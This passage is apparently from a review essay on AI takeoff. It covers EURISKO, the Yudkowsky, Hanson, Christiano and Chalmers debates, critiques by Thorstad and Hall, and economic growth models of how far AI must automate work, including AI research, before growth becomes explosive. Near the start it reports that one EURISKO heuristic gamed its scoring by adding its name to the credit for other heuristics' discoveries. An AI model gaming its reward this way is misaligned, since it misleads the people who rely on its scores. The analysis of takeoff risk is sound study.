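3. It applied heuristics to other heuristics, for example by narrowing a rule that often failed or broadening one that worked well.
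4. It tested the new rules on the subject and kept those that scored well.

In 1981 Lenat won a national tournament of the space-war game *Traveller* with a fleet he designed using EURISKO, and he won again the next year under changed rules. But he had guided the search and discarded poor results himself, and he gave the program only about 40 percent of the credit. EURISKO could also reward the wrong heuristics. One new heuristic earned almost the highest possible score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

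Useful new heuristics eventually became rare. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. In the programming language Lisp, a simple mathematical idea took only a short piece of code, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful idea. Heuristics needed longer code, and small changes to it usually produced nonsense. Lenat gave EURISKO a better notation for heuristics, which helped, but a person had to make that improvement. He later started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, because he had concluded that a program needs to know a great deal before it can learn much by itself.

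The evidence from EURISKO is also thin. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) reported that, as far as its author knew, nobody had confirmed Lenat's results or even seriously tried to.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes ordinary improvement from recursive self-improvement, which means getting better at getting better. EURISKO improved at the war game and for a while made useful heuristics, but it didn't keep getting better at making them. In the terms of Yudkowsky's comparison, its k was below 1. This may have been because it lacked general intelligence, because it had little knowledge, or because its computers were extremely slow by later standards, and a single failure can't show which of these mattered.

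In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) found similar failures across half a century of attempts. Programs either learned within a fixed area or were general only because people had programmed them to be. He considered AM and EURISKO the closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, and noted that genetic programming, which evolves code by mutation and selection, had hit the same limit. Some researchers had concluded that a machine that could improve itself indefinitely was impossible, and they called the belief in one the "bootstrap fallacy".

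Hall gives a general reason for expecting learning systems to stall. A learner has to favour some explanations over others, or it would have too many to search through. Stronger preferences make it learn faster, but they also restrict what it can learn and make it more likely to settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Animals have similar limits. Chimpanzees would never create an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, however long they worked at it.

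Hall nonetheless thought unlimited self-improvement was possible. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways, but others start from different assumptions, and a scientific community can eventually find the assumptions that work. Science has kept improving its own methods, and he saw no upper bound on what it could learn. He therefore placed the threshold for such self-improvement above ordinary human ability, at a community of AI systems that each match a research scientist. A very fast machine of average intelligence might just get a lot of work done without improving itself.

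If takeoff requires AI to match people only at AI research, it can begin before AI matches them in general. This threshold conflicts with the stronger claim that takeoff can start while AI is still worse than people at AI research.

Hall's own paper describes a difficulty for any such threshold. Evolution has no intelligence, and by the reasoning applied to AM it should have run out of improvements with single-celled life, but it went on to produce people. Hall took this as a sign that some method can keep a search manageable as its products become more complex. Evolution needed billions of years, though, so it shows that a process can start far below human level and keep going, but not that it can do so quickly.

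Hall also considered what machines could do without people. A machine that would stall alone might still speed up a laboratory considerably if people supplied the judgement it lacked. He expected the first human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field. He was wrong about programming, which became one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI did well. The ability to self-improve need not be the last to develop.

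### Gradual improvement or a sudden jump

Paul Christiano accepts that AI will improve AI, but expects the effect to build up gradually. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he argued that before there is an AI that excels at self-improvement, there will be one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre system would already speed up research somewhat, and people would have a strong incentive to use it. By the time an excellent system appeared, its predecessors would already have sped up progress. The argument is a reason to expect acceleration before human-level AI, because a system can help with AI research long before it can replace the researchers.

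In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that their effects had to be proportional. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but none was a powered aeroplane that flew 80 percent slower. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than 10 percent of humanity's effect on the world.

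Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not trying to produce animals that could build an economy, whereas companies will deliberately pursue useful AI at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that this difference doesn't establish that AI will improve smoothly. He thought that if a few genetic changes could make a mind so much more general, AI researchers might also come across a small change with a very large effect.

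Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He doubted that earlier systems could change the economy much, partly because of regulation and reluctance to adopt them. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up most of the remaining time, so an AI that could design one in an hour would make little difference.

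This part of his reply is about economic output, and it could be right even if AI research speeds up well in advance. In one of his own scenarios, an AI first helps with experiments inside a company, then designs a better version of itself, and the company responds by giving it ten times as much computing power. Measuring research speed might reveal the coming change even if GDP did not.

The nuclear pile partly supports each view. Almost all its useful power would come after k passed 1, as Yudkowsky's view requires. But the number of fissions set off by each initial one rises from 10 to 100 as k goes from 0.9 to 0.99, so a detector shows the pile approaching criticality. Fermi used such readings and his knowledge of the relevant physics to predict the layer at which the pile would go critical. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,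 describes a hypothetical in which an unknown effect suddenly raises the pile's k from 1.0006 to 1.02, and the reaction grows too fast for anyone to stop. Nobody has a theory of AI improvement good enough to rule out a similar surprise.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where the improvement would take place. They argued on a blog in 2008 and published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson argued that the whole economy already improves itself. Better tools help people make still better tools, and computers help engineers design the next computers. He asked why this had not caused an explosion if recursion was enough to cause one. One of his examples was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who had proposed computer tools that people would use to keep improving the tools themselves.

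If Hanson is right, a single AI project would get most of its improvements from outside, by buying chips and copying other people's ideas. It would have to become very large before it reached crossover, the point where its own contribution mattered more. Grace compared two imaginary projects, each starting at a tenth of the size of the rest of the world and growing at the same initial pace. The project that supplied all its own inputs grew explosively much sooner and more abruptly than the one that relied on the world, which reached crossover only when it had grown as large as the world.

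Hanson's objection is mainly an argument against one project racing ahead of all the others. It doesn't settle whether AI developers as a group could speed up by using one another's systems. Yudkowsky's best answer to Engelbart's example is that the tools left the user's brain unchanged. An AI that could do the user's thinking would remove that limit, but one that only wrote code faster would be much more like Engelbart's tools.

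### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's argument into a more careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Like Good's, his argument starts from human-level AI, so it can show only that this level is sufficient to begin the process.

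The second step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, it gets better at designing other intelligent systems in the same proportion. Under this thesis, a system that is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

If each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations. That would be 73 years if each generation took a year, and about 17 months if each took a week. Proportional improvement alone therefore gives exponential growth, at a speed that depends on the generation time. Growth becomes explosive only if the generations get shorter or the percentage improvement gets larger. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation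 time falls rapidly towards zero.

Chalmers supported proportionality with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that a relatively small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections are sound, but the second matters less to an early takeoff, which requires only that gains in design ability lead to further gains in design ability.

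Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the growth rates Chalmers and Bostrom expect. He thinks the claim is extraordinary and needs evidence to match. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, that energy and factories impose physical limits, and that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power.

His main example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the pace took 18 times the effort. This contradicts Bostrom's assumption of constant effort but has a limited effect on his conclusion. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million, so even with the extra effort, recalcitrance measured in transistors fell by a factor of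 about 165,000.

Thorstad's more damaging objection is that transistors are a poor measure of intelligence. A leading chip had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

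Whether a gain counts as linear depends partly on the scale. In the Elo system used for chess ratings, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the weaker player. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows about tenfold each time. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* raised the same problem by asking whether a computer that can forecast the weather a few days further ahead is smarter by a fixed amount or by a multiple. For takeoff, the useful measure is how much an AI adds to the pace of AI research, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure.

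Thorstad's bottleneck objection implies a limit on takeoff but doesn't rule it out. He notes that if nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. That would prevent unlimited growth, but AI research at ten times its usual pace would do five years of work in six months. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not be a serious problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A takeoff that began below human level could be much smaller than that and still change how long people had to prepare.

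Whether physical limits matter also depends on how far the growth has to go. Muehlhauser (2012) made a similar point in reply to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had argued that computational complexity prevents a method of improvement from being extended indefinitely. Muehlhauser argued that an intelligence explosion only requires a program to improve until it vastly outperforms people, which it could do even if it can't solve every hard problem efficiently.

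### Disputes about facts and about definitions

Yudkowsky and Hall seem to disagree about whether a takeoff needs human-level AI, but part of the disagreement is about the word "general". LessWrong describes a seed AI as an artificial general intelligence, while Yudkowsky's table allows for a self-improving system without general intelligence. A machine might do AI research as well as the best scientists but be unable to manage an office. It would meet Hall's threshold if there were enough copies to form a community, but it would still be below human level under a definition that requires the ability to do nearly all intellectual work.

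Yudkowsky thinks a system that is worse than human scientists at research might be enough to begin a takeoff, while Hall thinks such a system would stall. This is a factual disagreement about how much the system could improve its successor, so better definitions can't settle it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky likewise agree that weaker systems will come first. They disagree about how much those systems will change, and about whether one more improvement could have a far larger effect than those before it. They also disagree about GDP, which is a separate factual question.

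Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) reframed his dispute with Hanson as a question about returns, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. The paper quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg's 2010 complaint of "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could happen. The question about returns doesn't require deciding what counts as human level, and it can have different answers depending on whether people are still involved in the research. If AI made research twice as fast while people still chose the experiments, Hall's threshold would be too high as a requirement for starting a takeoff, though it could still be right for self-sustaining acceleration.

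## Growth models and how much automation they require

Economists have since built many of the models that Sandberg found missing in 2010, though one of the first, by Hanson, dates from 2001. In some models, growth changes once machines take over a few percent of people's work, and in others only once they take over almost all of it. Most of this difference comes from one assumption about whether a large supply of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

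### Why output buys machines but not people

In an economy where workers earn 60 percent of all income, a standard growth model makes output proportional to K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 32 percent. That leaves a third less output per machine to pay for repairs and new machines. Growth from adding machines therefore slows and eventually stops, unless technology also improves.

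When machines can do the workers' jobs, output becomes Y = AK, where A is what one unit of capital produces in a year. Doubling the machines then doubles both output and the money available for more machines. If people invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate sA − δ. With s at 25 percent and δ at 5 percent, the economy grows by 7.5 percent a year if a machine produces half its cost in a year, and by 20 percent if it produces its full cost.

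Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) describes A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is fixed, growth is fast but steady. If A keeps rising, growth is explosive, and the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. They are less sure about automating research alone. That might speed up growth if many machines can usefully work on research at once, but it might not if something else limits the pace of discovery.

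Rapid growth doesn't require production to be fully automated. Machines only have to substitute for people well enough that adding machines can make up for a fixed number of workers. Automation matters most in the industries that make machines. If robots could build more robots unaided, capital would multiply quickly even if people still did some of the work of making consumer goods. How quickly consumption grew would depend on how much that remaining human work limited it.

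Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth at some point even if robots stop improving, provided that people can build one that does all work at some price. As other technology raises wages, that robot eventually becomes cheaper than a worker. Until then, a machine could match people's abilities for decades and barely affect growth.

A fixed supply of land and other natural resources weakens the loop. In one version of their model, growth settles at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. Today those inputs include labour and earn about two thirds of income, so technological progress of 1 percent a year gives growth of about 1.5 percent. If machines replaced labour and natural resources earned 5 percent of income, growth would hold steady at 20 percent a year instead of accelerating.

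### Faster growth while people keep some jobs

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), calculated how growth would change as computers took over jobs. Nobody invents machine intelligence on a particular date in his model. Computers get steadily cheaper, and once a machine that can replace a worker is a good enough investment, people buy as many as the economy can use. With his figure for the importance of other capital, the growth rate is

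(g + hn + cp) / (0.5 − c)

Here g is the growth of general technology, n is the growth of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights h and c measure how much human labour and computers contribute to production.

Hanson set g at 1 percent, n at 1.5 percent and p at about 35 percent, which halves computer prices every two years. At first, labour's weight h is 0.25 and computers' weight c is 0.02, and the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year, doubling every 16 years. When machines can do every job, labour's weight passes to computers, so h falls to zero and c rises to 0.27. The economy then grows by 45 percent a year, doubling every 18 months.

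Most of that increase doesn't require full automation. In Hanson's scenario where customers insist on human service in some jobs, h falls only to 0.05 and the economy doubles every 27 months, growing about 31 percent a year. His formula gives 17.5 percent if machines take over half of labour's weight and about 10 percent if they take over a quarter.

These results depend heavily on computer prices. If prices stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of 2.9 percent before automation and only 4.3 percent after it. The large jump occurs because computers, the fastest-improving part of the economy, go from a very small role in production to a large one. To keep his estimates conservative, Hanson also assumed that doubling every input gives less than double the output. This is why full automation without cheaper computers raises growth much less in his model than in the Y = AK model.

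He then tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. Once machines take over just 4 percent of labour's weight, this economy has no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. The threshold is so low because the parameter values that reproduced ordinary growth already put the model close to the point where growth accelerates. Hanson preferred the version with fixed technological progress, so that nobody could attribute his results to a peculiar feature of the model.

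Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked when growth would become explosive. If machines do all the work of producing goods, and technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any date. If machines do all the research, and existing ideas make new ones easier to find, output reaches infinity at a finite date.

They also found a case in which partial automation is enough. In that case, growth is explosive when

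σ/(1 − f_Y) × f_A/(1 − φ) > 1

The share of tasks automated is f_Y in goods production and f_A in research. σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and φ is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if they make them harder to find. If half the tasks in each sector are automated and φ is one half, the left side equals 2σ, so growth is explosive if σ is above one half. This result assumes that machine work can make up for a shortage of human work at a steady rate of exchange, which Jones has since done much to dispute.

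### The threshold in a model with AI research

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds, has extended this approach with three economists. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat software and computer hardware as separate fields of research, each of which AI can help to advance. They find that growth is explosive if

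f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f_Y is the automation share in the production of goods and services.
- f_S, f_H and f_A are the automation shares in software research, hardware research and research on all other technology.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in those three fields. The returns to research effort, r, are 1/β, so a β of 0.5 means that the technology doubles twice for each doubling of research effort.
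- α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share.

Each term is one route by which AI work leads to more AI work. Suppose the total amount of work that AI can do rises by 1 percent:

1. AI does a fraction f_S of software research, so total effort there rises by f_S percent. Software then improves by f_S/β_S percent, and the same chips can do that much more work.
2. Hardware research improves in the same way, so each dollar buys f_H/β_H percent more computing power.
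3. AI workers also produce goods and services. After the economy has invested part of the gain in ordinary capital, output is f_Y percent higher and can pay for that many more chips.
4. Better technology in the rest of the economy raises output by a further f_A/((1 − α)β_A) percent, which also pays for chips.

If these add up to more than 1 percent, each round of growth in AI work is larger than the one before. The left side of the condition is therefore equivalent to k in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile comparison, and the model gives a way to calculate k.

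Davidson and colleagues set β_S to 1, β_H to 0.2 and β_A to 3.1, with a labour share near 0.6. Research effort has yielded far more in hardware than elsewhere, so one doubling of effort gives five doublings of hardware but only about a third of a doubling of technology in general. With these values, automating a fraction f of the tasks in every sector makes the left side about 7.5f.

| Where AI does a fraction f of the tasks | Left side of the condition | Share needed for explosive growth |
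|---|---|---|
| Every sector | 7.5f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | 100% |
| Production of goods and services only | f | 100% |
| Other research only | 0.54f | Not possible |

AI that could do 13 percent of people's tasks in every sector would be far below human level. According to this model, explosive growth could begin long before AI matched people in general, and while people still did most of the AI research.

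The case for a takeoff from software research alone is weaker. At a β_S of 1, full automation brings the left side exactly to the threshold. If β_S were 0.8, automating 80 percent of software research would be enough, and if it were 1.25, even full automation would fall short. Economists infer the returns to software research from past progress and effort, and a small error in that estimate can change whether full automation is enough.

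The 13 percent figure depends even more on hardware. If hardware research paid off half as well as it has in the past, the threshold for every sector would rise to 20 percent. With no further hardware progress, it would be 39 percent. Chips have improved steadily for about 60 years, but an estimate of past returns can't show whether they will stay this high as designers use up the easier improvements.

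Hardware also explains why this model is more favourable to an explosion than its 2017 predecessor. In the earlier condition, 1 − φ takes the place of β_A, and its value was 0.5 in the example with half of all tasks automated. The newer value of 3.1, which makes ideas much harder to find, would reduce the left side in that example from 2σ to about 0.3σ. Automation in the general economy would then fall far short of what an explosion requires, at least if σ is around 1. The 2026 model avoids this problem because AI runs on chips and software, which have been much easier to improve than technology as a whole.

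Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper, that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. But the condition itself gives a ratio of five. The figure of ten is close to the ratio between hardware research and research on other technology, which is about nine. One of the four, Anton Korinek, now heads economic studies at the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company with an obvious interest in the subject, though he did the research while at the University of Virginia.

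### What happens on either side of the threshold

Growth would speed up before the economy reached the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the long-run growth rate. At that level, k is about 0.6. At 12 percent, it would be about 0.9, and each initial gain would eventually multiply about tenfold, by the same arithmetic as in Fermi's pile. An economy with just under 13 percent of its tasks automated could therefore grow extremely fast without meeting the definition of explosive growth.

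An economy just above the threshold might take a very long time to accelerate noticeably, because the condition determines only whether growth keeps accelerating, not how quickly. If an economy grows by 3 percent a year at first and its growth rate doubles each time output doubles, it would reach infinite output in about 33 years. If each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only 7 percent, this would take about 333 years, and for the first century the economy would be hard to tell from one with steady growth. Davidson and colleagues warn that output may take many decades to diverge when the feedback is only slightly stronger than necessary.

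They also simulated a much stronger case, in which the economy reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. The left side of the condition is about 1.33, of which software research contributes 1. The result is compatible with AI that can't do most jobs, but it assumes that people no longer do any software research. It therefore doesn't support the bolder claim that a rapid takeoff can begin while people still set part of the pace of AI research.

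The simulation also starts from recent trends in AI, which are much faster than growth in the rest of the economy. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds a year. If both trends continued, the world's AI chips could do roughly ten times as much each year as the year before. From that starting rate, even moderate feedback produces enormous growth within a few years. But the starting rate depends on spending that has risen far faster than the economy, and spending can't keep rising that fast for long unless AI soon pays for more of it.

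The authors describe the six-year figure as illustrative. They left out the bottlenecks that many economists consider the main reason to doubt it.

### How weak links limit growth

A bottleneck matters only if other inputs can't make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If machine work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, the elasticity is the percentage rise in the use of machine work relative to human work. When the elasticity is above 1, plentiful machine work can increasingly replace scarce human work. When it is below 1, scarce human work limits output, however much machine work is available.

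Suppose that output requires two equally important tasks. Machines do the first, in quantity X, and people do the second, in quantity Z. Total output is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/ε

and ε is the elasticity of substitution. Both tasks and total output start at 1, and then machines do far more of the first task while people do the same amount of the second.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when machines do 100 times as much | Output when machines do 10,000 times as much |
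|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

If the machine's task makes up half the economy and the elasticity is 0.5, even infinite machine work only doubles output. If the task makes up 2 percent of the economy, infinite machine work raises output by about 2 percent.

Davidson and colleagues derived their 13 percent threshold by assuming an elasticity of exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. This is convenient because each task keeps a fixed share of total spending however cheap it becomes. It also prevents human tasks from becoming more of a limit as machine work becomes abundant.

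Several kinds of evidence suggest the true figure is lower. Trammell and Korinek take the elasticity between capital and labour to be no more than 1 at present, and one estimate that Jones and Tonetti cite puts it at 0.4 to 0.5. Economic history also counts against the Cobb-Douglas model. Aghion and colleagues observe that its simplest version, due to the economist Joseph Zeira, predicts that automation raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income. Yet both stayed roughly constant in the United States during the twentieth century, while a great deal of work was automated.

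This objection isn't decisive, because people may have invented new tasks as quickly as machines took over old ones, which would have kept the overall share of automated tasks constant. But anyone who uses the Cobb-Douglas model to predict an explosion should be able to explain why it didn't predict one from the tractor and the assembly line.

An elasticity below 1 makes the same history easier to understand. As machines make a product cheaper, people buy more of it, but its share of spending still falls. The economist William Baumol noticed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up more of it. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Automation approaches 100 percent, but the economy settles into steady growth, and workers still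 earn around two-thirds of income because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls such tasks weak links, because the least productive one limits the whole chain. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert or what hypothesis to test. Jones thinks it is quite possible that AI will speed up growth, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

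Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how much automation had contributed to past growth. They divided American industries into tasks and let the productivity of both machines and workers vary from task to task. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks had been automated each year, a step they call their "heroic measurement". They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs.

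They then calculated what would have happened if companies had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks. In the private business sector, 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks still done by people soon limited the gains from better machines, and most of the benefit came from moving more tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. The exact percentage depends on an AI tool's account of seventy years of industrial history, but the finding fits the rest of the evidence for weak links.

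It also shows that a future AI system that became a thousand times better at writing code, but could do nothing else, might have only a modest effect on output, and a smaller one than a system that was just adequate at ten new kinds of work.

### Whether automation can outpace the bottlenecks

Weak links slow growth at any given level of automation, but the level can change. In the two-task example, human work on the second task stayed the same, but in practice workers who lose the first task can move to the second. If people start out doing every task and machines then take over half, twice as many people can work on each remaining task. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit on output then rises fourfold, compared with twofold if workers don't move. If machines take over 90 percent of tasks, ten times as many people can work on each remaining one, and the limit rises a hundredfold.

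Growth therefore depends heavily on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. The limit would rise by about 4 percent a year if the share of tasks left to people halved every 35 years, and by about 15 percent a year if it halved every ten years. These figures are upper bounds because they assume that machine work is abundant wherever machines can do it and that workers can move to any task. A constant pace of automation gives steady growth. Growth can explode only if the pace increases or machines take over the last human tasks.

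Davidson and colleagues, who proposed the 13 percent threshold, answer the objection in roughly this way. They agree that bottlenecks are an important feature of the economics of AI. If AI could do only a fixed set of tasks, expanding the AI workforce would add less and less to output, and AI-driven growth would trail off. But they show that if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, this can offset the bottlenecks, and growth can still be explosive.

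The reply is mathematically correct, but it changes what the threshold means. With an elasticity of 1, growth would accelerate forever even if AI automated 13 percent of tasks and no more. With weak links, 13 percent would not be enough. Growth might speed up before AI reached human level, but it could keep speeding up only if AI went on to take over most of what people still did. The two questions about human-level AI are then hard to separate, because an early takeoff can last only if it soon leads to machines that can do nearly everything.

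Jones and Tonetti include a feedback of this kind in their own forecasts. Automation produces more ideas, the ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research. They consider two futures:

- If AI continues the broad pattern of automation since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075.
- If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth is explosive and income becomes infinite around 2060.

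Even in the faster scenario, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. The paper presents its numbers as preliminary, but the two scenarios differ by far more than any plausible error in the historical measurements. Which one to expect depends on whether AI will spread through other kinds of work as quickly as computers spread through the computer industry.

Critics of the paper mostly object to its assumptions about this pace. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, reports that growth rises to 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by then. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI researchers to the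 weight economists give to bottlenecks. The two explanations are compatible, because someone who expects machines to do every task within fifteen years has little reason to worry that the last unautomated tasks will limit growth.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine arguments against rapid growth, including production bottlenecks, regulation, problems with aligning AI and the pace of automation. They judged most of these unlikely to be decisive by themselves, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody could yet be highly confident of it. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper, describes explosive growth as about ten times the rate common in today's richest economies, while Coefficient Giving uses a threshold of 30 percent a year. Neither definition requires the growth rate to keep rising,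 so both are easier to satisfy than the condition in the 2026 model.

The review is also about AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. It therefore supports the claim that human-level AI could trigger rapid growth much more than the claim that 13 percent automation would be enough.

### Limits that remain after automation

Bottlenecks can persist even when machines do everything. Aghion and colleagues compare computers, which have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, with power plants, which have become only somewhat more efficient and are limited by thermodynamics. If output needs both computing and energy, and neither can replace the other, whichever improves more slowly eventually determines growth. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such limits will bind soon, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it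 to the Earth. Using more of that sunlight would still require building solar panels and power lines.

Ideas could also run out faster than AI can look for them. Research is hard partly because of the limits of human minds, such as the years it takes to learn what others already know, and AI might not have these limits. But if the easy discoveries in a field have already been made, AI would also be left with the harder ones. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where AI could replace the fishermen without changing what is in the pond.

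They also describe a case in which faster research stops innovation. Suppose each invention takes two steps, and machines do the first while people do the second. If AI makes the first step almost instantaneous, a rival can replace each new product almost as soon as it appears. Nobody can then profit from paying people to do the second step, so innovation stops. Governments and companies would probably find other ways to fund research before that happened, but the example shows that a model of technology alone can leave out the incentives of those who pay for research.

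Most of these models also leave out regulation and slow adoption. In Hanson's model, machines can work as soon as somebody invests in them. In reality, companies have to reorganise, courts have to decide who is liable when a machine makes a mistake, and power stations take years to build. Professional bodies may refuse to license machines, and voters may want to protect jobs, especially if labour's share of income falls towards zero, as Trammell and Korinek predict.

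In the 2026 condition, obstacles like these reduce the automation shares, because f counts the tasks that machines actually do. If AI could do 30 percent of the work in every sector, but companies and regulators allowed it to do only 5 percent, k would be about 0.4, far below the threshold. AI companies can introduce their own systems more easily than hospitals or law firms can adopt them, so f_S might rise much sooner than f_Y. Software research might then be almost fully automated while the rest of the economy had barely changed. Whether AI progress then took off would depend mainly on the returns to software research.

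## Models of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies will probably automate much of their own research while people still do some of it. How fast AI progress could become during that period depends on how much the remaining human work slows down everything else.

### The limit on partial automation

Suppose a research project takes a year, and AI makes a share *a* of the work instantaneous while the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes 1 − *a* years, so research becomes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, and Thorstad's example of a process with nine-tenths of its work sped up is one case. If AI does its share only ten times as fast as people, the gain is smaller.

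| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

The share here is a share of working time. If programming takes up 40 percent of a research team's time, an AI that instantly writes all the code makes the team at most 1.7 times as fast.

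The limit is exact only if nothing can make up for a shortage of human work. At the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 used earlier, automating half of all tasks could raise output fourfold rather than twofold. Researchers can make some substitutions. For example, a team short of good judgement can run ten mediocre experiments instead of one well-chosen one, if it has enough chips. But the gain could also be smaller than in the table, because the limit assumes that people move to whatever work is left, and a company's programmers may be poor at choosing experiments.

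Research could therefore go several times faster while people still did part of it, as the bolder claim about an early takeoff requires. But it could not keep speeding up for long unless AI took on more of the work. If AI's share stayed at 80 percent, research could never exceed five times its original pace, however fast the AI became.

### Davidson's simulation of the path to full automation

In the Open Philanthropy report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) simulated what happens as AI automates a growing share of cognitive tasks. The report defines takeoff as the period in which that share rises from 20 to 100 percent.

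In Davidson's model, an AI's abilities depend on effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train it multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as much calculation, effective compute doubles. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, though he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. He then estimated how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending would close that gap.

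| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, human effort only | 8 years |
| Full simulation, human effort only | about 12 years |
| Full simulation, with AI doing part of the work | about 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with varied assumptions | 2.9 years |

The first row is a simple estimate of the time needed to close the 10,000-fold gap at average growth of roughly threefold a year. The second row is longer because the full simulation includes bottlenecks that the simple estimate leaves out. The second and third rows differ only in AI's contribution, which shortens the time from 12 years to 5. This makes average progress 2.4 times as fast, with effective compute growing about sixfold a year instead of twofold.

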